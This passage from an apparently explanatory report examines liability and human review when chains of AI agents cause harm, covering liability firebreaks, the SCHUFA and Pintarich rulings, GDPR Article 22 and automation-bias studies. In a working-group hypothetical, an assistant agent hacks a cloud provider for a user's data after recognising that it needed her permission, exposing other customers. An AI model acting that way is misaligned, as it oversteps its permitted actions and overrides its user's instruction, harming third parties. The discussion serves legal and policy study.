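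The coordinating agent's developer is a sensible party to presume responsible, since it wrote the rules by which its agent chooses partners and could have made the agent record every handover. But the presumption fits some chains poorly. For example, the pharmacy might have switched off a setting that restricted its agent to approved suppliers. In the original prescription chain, the clinic's agent, the pharmacy's agent and the drone pass the work along, and none of them coordinates the whole. Even where there is a coordinator, one of its helpers may coordinate several more, and the law would have to specify whether that helper's developer is also presumed responsible.

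### When everyone was careful

Joint and several liability and proportionate fault both divide liability among companies that are already liable, so neither helps if no company was at fault. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), examines this problem. It summarises the discussions of a working group that IMDA convened, with more than 20 members mainly from law firms, universities, government and companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. It makes no policy recommendations.

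The group worked through a hypothetical case in which Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive. She instructs it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document on the servers of a cloud provider, Z, which is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z to get them. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it identified the hack as requiring Alice's permission, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

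The group worked out what each party should have done by starting from what that party could control. The model's developer could train it to follow instructions, add safeguards against illegal acts and disclose the limits of those safeguards. The company that supplied the browser tool could perhaps block known harmful sites, although its tool worked as designed. Company Y could test the agent, give Alice ways to supervise it and warn her of the remaining risks. Alice should perhaps have to meet only the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and the group doubted that she should have to watch the agent constantly. Z's security met the industry standard in the hypothetical. If it had been poor, a court could have reduced Z's compensation and might also have held Z liable to its customers.

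The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if every company had taken reasonable care. A negligence claim could also fail because the companies' relationship with Z and its customers was too distant, or because a cyberattack was not a foreseeable result of booking a class. Most members thought existing common law could handle many cases involving agents, but expected claimants to find them very hard to prove.

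The group therefore also considered strict liability for a defined set of companies, such as the model's developer, the system's provider and the deployer. A victim could claim from any of them without proving fault, and the companies would then divide the cost, perhaps according to how much control each had.

Some members feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market, or that Alice would be careless if she never had to pay. Others replied that even a careful company chose to release an agent it knew to be unpredictable. That reply is persuasive in the case of Z's customers, who did not choose to use the agent and gained nothing from it.

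Possible compromises included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount owed, or covering only losses within one or two "hops" of the company. A one-hop limit might cover Z's losses from the break-in but not the later identity theft. It would make the companies' risk easier to insure but leave out the people with the least control over what happened.

### Firebreaks in the prescription chain

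Companies can also agree on who is liable before anything goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues start from ordinary subcontracting. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. A holds B liable for C's mistakes, and B tries to recover its losses from C. In a long chain, though, the person who set the original task cannot be expected to check on every agent further along.

The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that such chains may need "liability firebreaks". At an agreed point, an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream, without passing it further along, or stop and ask the human it is working for to renew its authority. Since software cannot owe money, the operator has to accept any liability on the agent's behalf.

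In the prescription chain, a firebreak would work as follows:

1. The clinic's agent offers the prescription to the pharmacy's agent on condition that the pharmacy accept liability for everything from that point on. If the pharmacy has authorised its agent to accept, the chain continues. Otherwise it stops, and a doctor at the clinic decides what to do.
2. The drug is out of stock, so the pharmacy's agent calls an outside agent, which a wholesaler runs, to find a substitute. The pharmacy is already liable to the patient for whatever that agent does.
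3. The pharmacy's agent asks the outside agent to accept liability for its own part. If the wholesaler has authorised this, the pharmacy can recover from it after compensating the patient for a bad substitute.
4. If the outside agent refuses, the pharmacy must bear the risk alone or have its agent stop and ask a human.

In the last step, the question should go to the patient if the chain is working for her, but she probably can't judge whether one drug can replace another. The clinic's doctor could, so the agreement should name the doctor.

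A firebreak at the pharmacy would leave the clinic liable for a wrong diagnosis, because that happened upstream. The misunderstanding about 30 mg happened at the handover itself, so the agreement would have to specify that the receiving company is liable for how its agent reads a message. That might be unfair if the message was ambiguous, but the patient would know whom to claim from.

To choose between accepting liability and stopping, the pharmacy also has to estimate what the risk would cost. If one substitute in 10,000 causes a $100,000 injury, accepting liability costs the pharmacy an average of $10 per order. A pharmacy that earns $8 on the order should refuse. If the rate is one in 100,000, the average cost is $1 and accepting makes sense. But the pharmacy's agent may have found the wholesaler's agent a minute earlier and have no information about which rate applies. Tomašev and colleagues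 want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, which would help here because a wrong guess about the rate could kill someone.

### Who stands behind the acceptance

An agent's acceptance of liability is useful only to the extent that its operator can pay. If the company behind the outside agent has $10,000 in assets, it can pay at most a tenth of the bill for a $100,000 injury, so it has good reason to accept any liability it is asked to take. The pharmacy also needs to know that the company authorised its agent to make the promise, since a dispute about authority could delay payment for years.

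Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent taking on a task put up a stake of money, held in escrow until the task is settled. The agent's side can lose the stake if the other side successfully challenges the work. This discourages careless promises, but a $5,000 stake would cover only 5% of the patient's loss. A stake covering the full loss would tie up $100,000 for every prescription in progress.

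Insurance is more practical because the insurer can spread rare losses over many orders. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), which studies agents that act inside people's online accounts, would make an agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its permitted task. It also suggests that providers of high-risk agents may have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions, the platform for negligent security, and the certifier for a grossly negligent review. The paper's economic model does not prove that this division is best, but requiring financial backing before the agent starts work directly addresses the problem of the $10,000 company. For a firebreak to protect the patient, the pharmacy's agent should accept another agent's promise only with proof of that backing.

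### Paying the victim first

The most common objection to dividing responsibility is that it lets each company blame the others and leaves the victim to work out who is responsible. PPC Land's *Singapore maps who is liable when AI agents cause harm* reports that the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of regulators, found that liability spreads across the companies behind an agent in ways no single regulatory regime can resolve. If three regulators and three companies each handle only part of the problem, an injured patient may wait years for an answer.

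This objection is strong against proportionate liability, under which the patient has to establish each company's share and bears the loss if one cannot pay. It is much weaker against joint and several liability, because one company can pay her in full before the others have agreed on anything. The IMDA group also considered naming one company in advance, chosen for its ability to pay or its closeness to the victim, to pay first and then recover from the rest. Britain already requires insurers to do this for crashes involving self-driving cars. In the prescription chain, the pharmacy or the clinic could pay first, which would give the patient the main benefit of the deployer view while leaving the vendor a reason to improve its software.

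Whoever pays first still bears costs. A pharmacy with 30% of the fault would pay $100,000 and then have to recover $70,000 from the other companies. If experts and lawyers cost it $40,000, it would gain only $30,000 by trying, so it might settle for less or give up. The IMDA group worried about how long such disputes would take and found it hard to say which company should pay first. Contracts can also prevent recovery. For instance, a shop that has agreed to cover Meta's losses may compensate a customer after signing away its claim against the company that could have corrected the fault. A law that makes deployers pay first should therefore limit how far suppliers can use contracts to avoid contributing.

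The arrangement also works only for harms that money can settle. When a chain wrongly refuses a mortgage, the applicant may want the bank to reconsider before someone else buys the house. One company can advance the compensation for the others, but it may have no power to correct another company's score or reverse another's refusal.

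## Where in a chain the law finds the decision

Under European data protection law, a mortgage applicant has rights to human review, to an explanation of the logic and to contest the result only if someone has made an automated "decision" about her. In a chain, each company can describe its own part as something else. The credit agency can say that it only supplied a score, and the bank can say that one of its employees made the decision, even if the employee did little more than read the score. If a court accepted both descriptions, the applicant would have none of these rights, even though a machine had in practice decided her application.

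### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interprets this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

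There are three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if:

- this is necessary for a contract between the person and a data controller, meaning an organisation that determines why and how personal data are used;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. A decision may rest on health data or other sensitive information only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The diagnosing agent in the prescription chain works almost entirely on health data, so the clinic's contract with the patient would not be enough to justify an automated diagnosis.

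When Article 22 doesn't apply, a company still needs a lawful basis for using the data and must follow the general principles of data protection law, including accuracy and fairness, according to the British regulator's guidance, ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*. But the person affected loses the specific right to have a human review the decision.

In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that putting an employee at the end of the process is not enough to keep credit decisions outside Article 22. Companies had generally believed that it was, according to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*.

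### The credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. After SCHUFA sent a bank negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

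Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. An earlier German ruling suggested that it could not. CIPL's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024) notes that in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, under pre-GDPR law, that people had no right to see how a credit score was calculated, partly because a person made the final decision.

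A person made the final decision in OQ's case too. Noguera reports that a bank employee refused the loan. The CJEU applied the conditions of Article 22 to the score, and its judgment does not discuss what the employee did or how carefully.

The CJEU held that the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define, is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated in its question. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, an agency that produces it automatically has already made a decision under Article 22.

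The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have to explain, but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could therefore avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The Court was right to reject this reading, which would have turned the accountability horizon into a legal defence.

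Oddly, the ruling makes SCHUFA's compliance with the law depend on what its customers do with its scores. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone with that score, while the other treats it as a reason to ask for payslips. SCHUFA has then made an automated decision in the first case and possibly not in the second, even though it did the same thing in both.

Which step counts as the decision also determines who must provide a human reviewer. If the score is the decision, OQ can ask SCHUFA for a person to review it. That person could remove a debt that belongs to someone else but could not grant the loan, so OQ would still need the bank to reconsider. The Court did not decide whether the bank's refusal was also an automated decision, and its reasoning does not rule out counting both.

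The Court also did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden court had to determine whether a German statute authorised the scoring, and it had serious doubts because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production. Without a valid exception, the prohibition would apply.

The ruling also limits what an organisation can gain by appointing a reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that after *SCHUFA*, a company can follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

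The same paper observes that an outsider can almost never prove that a human really made a decision. The CJEU's approach partly avoids that difficulty, because a court can compare scores with refusals without finding out what an employee was thinking.

### What the agency has to explain

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on how automated decisions must be explained (Case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

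The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because she could not understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the interests on both sides. CIPL reports that the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended a similar procedure in 2024.

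In a chain, even a good explanation of this kind may be incomplete. Suppose an agency tells an applicant that her score was 590 and would have been 620 if she had lived at her address for longer. She doesn't know whether 620 would have got her the loan, because the bank sets the cut-off. The bank can tell her the cut-off is 600 but not why she scored 590. She needs both answers to know that she was refused the loan because she had moved recently.

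SCHUFA introduced a simpler score in 2026. It adds up points for twelve published criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card, so that people can work out their own result. This makes the score much easier to check and explain, but it does not affect who makes the decision. If a bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, the score is just as decisive when its criteria are public.

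### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. It took the phrase from the Wiesbaden court's question and accepted that court's finding about refusals. German courts have since disagreed about when a score is decisive. In March 2025, the regional court in Bamberg held that SCHUFA's scoring breached Article 22. Other courts have dismissed similar claims because the claimants could not show that a particular lender had relied mainly on the score.

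A high refusal rate is good evidence of reliance but does not prove it. Suppose a bank refuses 930 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its employees may be copying the score, or they may be reading the payslips and reaching the same conclusion. Cases where the other evidence favours the applicant help to show which. If 100 of the 1,000 had a high, stable income and few debts, and the bank refused 90 of them anyway, the score was almost certainly decisive. If it refused only 30, its employees were probably weighing the evidence. The bank has these records and the applicant does not, so the right is hard to use if a court leaves her to prove reliance.

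Companies can also reduce the weight of each score without reducing the role of automation. CIPL points out that a lender can buy scores from several agencies, which it says makes any one of them much less responsible. Suppose that a bank uses three scores and refuses anyone who gets two or more low ones. Each agency gives 10% of applicants a low score, independently of the others. An applicant with a low score from the first agency then loses the loan only if at least one of the other two also scores her low, and the chance of that is

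1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

That is far below "almost all cases", so no single score seems to be decisive, yet the three scores and a fixed rule together account for every refusal. The true figure would be higher because real agencies use overlapping data, but the problem remains. A court could solve it by treating the bank's use of the rule as the automated decision, provided that the court did not count a final signature as human involvement.

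The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could also apply further upstream. A phone company's software might flag an unpaid bill, the flag might lower the credit score, and the score might cause the refusal. If a flag leads to a low score in 90% of cases and a low score leads to refusal in 95%, the flag leads to refusal in at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. The connection usually weakens with each further link. Over five steps at 95% each, the figure falls to about 77%. A test based on reliance therefore sets a rough limit on how far upstream the decision can be found, although the Court has not said where that limit is.

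### The objection from the agencies

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) wants courts to confine the ruling to credit scoring on similar facts. It is a think tank within a law firm, and more than 85 member companies help to fund it. CIPL argues in its paper that companies which produce scores may not take part in the process in which their customers use them. That process can have many inputs, and the output may pass to other organisations. The strongest form of the objection is that an upstream company cannot know how its clients use its output, and so cannot know whether it has made a decision.

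CIPL adds that financial regulators already hold the lender responsible and do not let it outsource its obligations. In their contracts, agencies typically tell lenders to consider factors besides the score. Some services also let a lender set the risk parameters, so the lender plays a large part in producing the score it relies on. A broad reading could also cover fraud checks that have to block a suspicious payment within moments, often to the customer's benefit.

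The point about fraud checks is good, because a service that scores a payment in real time may be only one of a dozen inputs. The point about ignorance is much weaker for a credit agency, which has a contract with each lender. It can ask how the lender uses its scores, require records of how often employees depart from them, and refuse to supply a lender whose employees never do. CIPL itself says that where a customer relies heavily on the output, the provider must ensure that the customer can use one of Article 22's exceptions. A provider could hardly do that without finding out how much the customer relies on the output.

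The paper also concedes that it is not uncommon for lenders to initially refuse applicants solely because of a low score. A contract that forbids this is poor evidence that it doesn't happen. An agency can also explain how it calculated a score without knowing anything about the lender, and that explanation was most of what OQ wanted.

A regulated bank can still answer to its financial regulator for lending badly while the agency answers to the applicant for the score. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* goes further and suggests that the AI Act's duties on providers point to joint controllership, in which the provider and the deployer share responsibility under the GDPR for the use of personal data.

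### A hiring filter

Two years before the *SCHUFA* judgment, Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) examined how Article 22 applies to a process with several stages, some automated and some not. It identified five complications, which a hypothetical hiring process can illustrate.

ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* lists CV screening as one use of AI. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. Software scores the CVs and rejects the 900 that score below 70. A recruiter carefully reads the remaining 100 and chooses ten people. If 150 of the applicants could do the job well and the software rejects 90 of them, even a perfect recruiter can choose only from the other 60. The company hires ten good people and can truthfully say that a human chose each of them, but no human considered the 90 capable applicants the software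 rejected.

Only 10% of applicants in this process received human input, including every successful one. As Binns and Veale point out in discussing selective automation, a process can have real human involvement in general and none for a particular group. Article 22 protects individuals, so a court should look separately at the 900 applicants who received no human input.

It is also unclear which step is the decision. It could be the software's rejection, the recruiter's final choice, or the choice of 70 as the cut-off. If lowering the cut-off to 60 would have let another 150 people through, the manager who set it determined their outcome. That was a human choice, but she made it without seeing any CVs or judging any of those people individually.

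It is also unclear whether Article 22 requires an actual effect or only a possible one. The software could have rejected any of the 1,000 applicants, but it rejected 900. If the article covers only those 900, the company can't know whom it protects until the software has run. Yet the GDPR requires companies to tell people about such automated decisions when collecting their data. That duty makes much more sense if a possible rejection is enough.

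An early stage can also close off outcomes without rejecting anyone. Suppose the software sorts applicants into one pile for trainee managers and another for warehouse staff, and the recruiter then interviews all 1,000. Everyone meets a human with real power to hire. But an applicant in the warehouse pile cannot become a trainee manager, however well she interviews, because the recruiter is not considering her for that job.

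Binns and Veale's last complication is that looking for the final decision draws attention away from the steps before it. In a 2022 Jotwell review, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt called this perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated steps shape the choices that the final decision-maker sees. Her example is software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay, whose estimate may inform a human decision about insurance or housing.

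*SCHUFA* settles some of the questions this analysis raises. If the recruiter saw all 1,000 CVs with their scores and rejected 880 of the 900 low scorers, a court could well find that the score was decisive. The sorting into piles should count too, since nobody in the warehouse pile gets the other job. But the judgment does not settle whether possible effects are enough or how to treat the manager's cut-off. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic processes, and one ruling about one kind of score does not prove them wrong.

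An upstream output can affect a person, and give her a grievance, even if nobody acts on it. SyRI, a Dutch government system, produced reports on people who might be committing welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court agreed that submitting a risk report had a significant effect on the person, though not a legal one. The court left open whether the report met Article 22's definition of an automated decision, but took the effect into account when it considered whether the legislation violated the right to private life.

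### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian court reached almost the opposite result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In December 2014, a taxpayer who owed tax and interest received a letter from the tax office stating that it would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including the interest. He paid, but the tax office later said he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it. An official had entered some details into a computer template, which generated the letter, and had not checked the letter before it went out.

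The Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, as well as some outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression with no such process behind it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, now that agencies were automating complex decisions that once needed a human mind.

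*Pintarich* is a troubling precedent for chains. Article 22 gives people extra rights when no human is involved, but under the majority's test, the absence of a human can mean that there is no decision to enforce or challenge. An agency that automated everything might therefore make no decisions. The outcome differs from *Moffatt*, in which Air Canada had to compensate a customer for wrong information from its chatbot, although that was a negligence claim and *Pintarich* concerned a statutory power to waive interest.

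The ruling is narrower than it may sound, because the official had not meant to waive the interest and no statute authorised the template program to decide the matter. Some Australian statutes, including the one on social security administration, let agencies use computer programs to make decisions and treat those decisions as the responsible official's own. A person can challenge such a decision in the usual way.

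Reform since then has been piecemeal. In 2023, the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. A separate amendment to the Privacy Act, passed that year, requires organisations from 10 December 2026 to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make using personal information. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so it can apply to a program that scores an applicant as well as one that refuses her. But the disclosure does not give her the right to have anyone reconsider her case.

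### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which have applied since 5 February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If an employee approves whatever the score indicates, that approval would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

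The Act also removes the general prohibition. A company may now make most significant decisions automatically if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about such decisions and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. With these safeguards, a British lender could automate its refusals fairly freely. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, so a clinic whose agents relied on health data would usually need explicit consent or a law allowing the processing in the public interest.

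The test focuses on the person who takes the decision, so it will usually lead to the bank. If the bank's employee only copied the score, the refusal was automated and the bank must provide the safeguards. The human review then takes place at the bank, where someone can grant the loan. But this may bring back the gap the CJEU wanted to close, since the bank still doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. A British court could follow *SCHUFA* and also treat the score as a decision, but it isn't bound to, because the judgment came after Brexit.

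Ministers can also make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could use this power to deal with chains, for example by providing that a reviewer who sees only another system's score is not meaningfully involved. The ICO is reviewing its older guidance on Article 22 because of the Act.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

The EU may also relax its rule. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a second part of the Digital Omnibus, separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The change would make it easier for a company to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made the same decision.

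The EU's data protection authorities said that the changes needed clarifying to make them "meaningful and legally sound" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the CJEU had interpreted it.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed course at least once. An early compromise text dropped the amendment to Article 22, which the digital rights campaign group EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But a later draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again contained a recital, or explanatory paragraph, on the subject. Under this recital, a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could take it, but the company should choose the least intrusive of several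 equally effective automated methods.

A change along these lines would mainly affect when a loan applicant is offered human intervention, since a bank that relied on the contract exception would still have to offer it after refusing her. The effect on credit agencies is less clear. Article 22 refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which does not have to mean the company that produced the score, so an agency might argue that its score was necessary for the applicant's contract with the bank.

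The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after MEPs agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions adopt a text, Article 22 applies in the wording that the CJEU interpreted in *SCHUFA*.

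## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors or only takes the blame

European and British data protection law make it easier for a lender to refuse a loan if a human takes a real part in the decision. That makes sense only if the human notices when the machine is wrong. Researchers test this by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. The share caught ranges from about one in seven to more than four in five.

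### How many errors reviewers catch

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the prescription chain. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with pictures of the right drug. Each pharmacist made 100 checks alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition model. In each set of 100, 24 bottles held the wrong pills.

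Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the misfilled bottles. The figure rose to 91.8% when the model correctly advised them to reject a bottle, and fell to 76.7% when it wrongly approved one. The half of the pharmacists whose display also showed the model's confidence did better in both situations, at 96.1% and 83.3%. But each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so with 15 pharmacists in each group, the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions out of 30.

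The pharmacists caught about 91% of all the misfilled bottles with the simpler display and 95% with the other, so the model made them better reviewers on balance. It also caused false alarms. When it wrongly flagged a correct bottle, pharmacists with the simpler display accepted the bottle 81.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% when they worked alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced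 radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A pharmacist can see that one pill is oval and the other round, but categorising a mammogram takes judgement, which a confident suggestion can sway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

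Review can work well when the reviewer has something to check against. In studies of medical notes produced by speech recognition, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of such tools. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented passage in a test of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, describing a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six emergency physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

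A randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, also supports human review. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that they usually spotted these, and that cardiologists using the model made fewer errors overall than those without it. But the 6.5% includes only fabrications the cardiologists noticed, so it could miss the most convincing ones.

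### What makes reviewers more or less careful

Reviewers are less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so takes extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found this among 2,784 people who used AI suggestions to extract greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than their demographics did.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study may therefore be much of the reason participants accepted wrong ones later. Time pressure also makes automation bias worse, according to a 2017 paper on aviation that the EDPS cites, because people who accept a computer's answer tend not to look for evidence against it.

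Explanations have mixed effects. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation. But a 2023 study found that explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had a reason, such as money, to care about the answer. An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

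People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave an identification task to participants from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public, who answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Overruling a correct diagnosis does as much harm as approving a wrong one, so an organisation that only counts overrides learns little about how good its reviewers are.

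Experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine studies recruited participants through Amazon's platform for small paid tasks, and these participants gained by working fast and had no stake in the answers. The four studies without evidence of bias all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. But the radiologists were also experts, and most of the less experienced ones followed the wrong suggestions.

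### Why the last link is a hard place to review from

The pharmacists who compared pills had everything they needed on the screen, but a pharmacist at the end of the prescription chain gets a package with a plausible label and cannot see the assumptions behind it. If the diagnosing agent assumed that the patient was not pregnant, the label will not show that. *For the record* points out that omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

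A reviewer may also struggle with the same cases that the machine got wrong. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) found that 93% of a similar pill-recognition model's mistakes were between drugs of the same colour and shape. People presumably confuse those pills too, so the errors that get past the earlier links are likely to be harder than average to spot.

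Reviewers can also miss errors out of boredom. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when failures are rare, so improving a machine can make its reviewer worse at catching the errors that remain. In the pill experiment, about one bottle in four was wrong, whereas Lester and colleagues put dispensing errors in practice at 1.5% of prescriptions, even after pharmacists' checks. They lowered their model's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that participants would see enough mistakes. Finding errors this often probably kept the participants more alert than they would be at work, where a pharmacist might find none all morning.

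The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it works properly.

In the prescription chain described earlier, a perfect reviewer at the last link would correct 380 of the 776 errors and leave the 396 from further upstream. Every wrong package that reaches the reviewer already has a machine's approval, so the relevant catch rate from the pill experiment is 76.7%. At that rate, the reviewer would catch 291 of the 380, and 485 patients would get the wrong outcome. At 13.6%, the lowest rate in the experiments, the reviewer would catch only 52, leaving 724 errors.

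### Clicking "approve" on a coding agent

The 13.6% figure comes from software development. Coding agents write and run programs, and many ask the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its agent Claude Code approve 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if repeated harmless requests wear down attention.

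Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check of its own, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the test was about dangerous commands. Developers protecting their own files might do better, but Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can delete files or send data elsewhere.

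The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than danger. Still, a plan comes up once, describes the purpose of the work and can be compared with what the user wanted, so it is much easier to judge than the sixtieth command in a row. This is an argument for reviewing work near the start of a chain.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

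The best-known case of rapid human review comes from American health insurance. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", picked out the claims, and the doctors could reject them without opening the patient's file.

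In its defense, Cigna told Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, that PxDx is a simple process for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments and is not powered by AI. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it rejects a claim. If so, the harm was smaller than in a system that blocks an operation. But none of this shows that the doctors reviewed anything. A doctor who has not opened the file has the authority to stop a denial but lacks the information and time to know when to do so.

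Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors controlled PxDx. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to go ahead, Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

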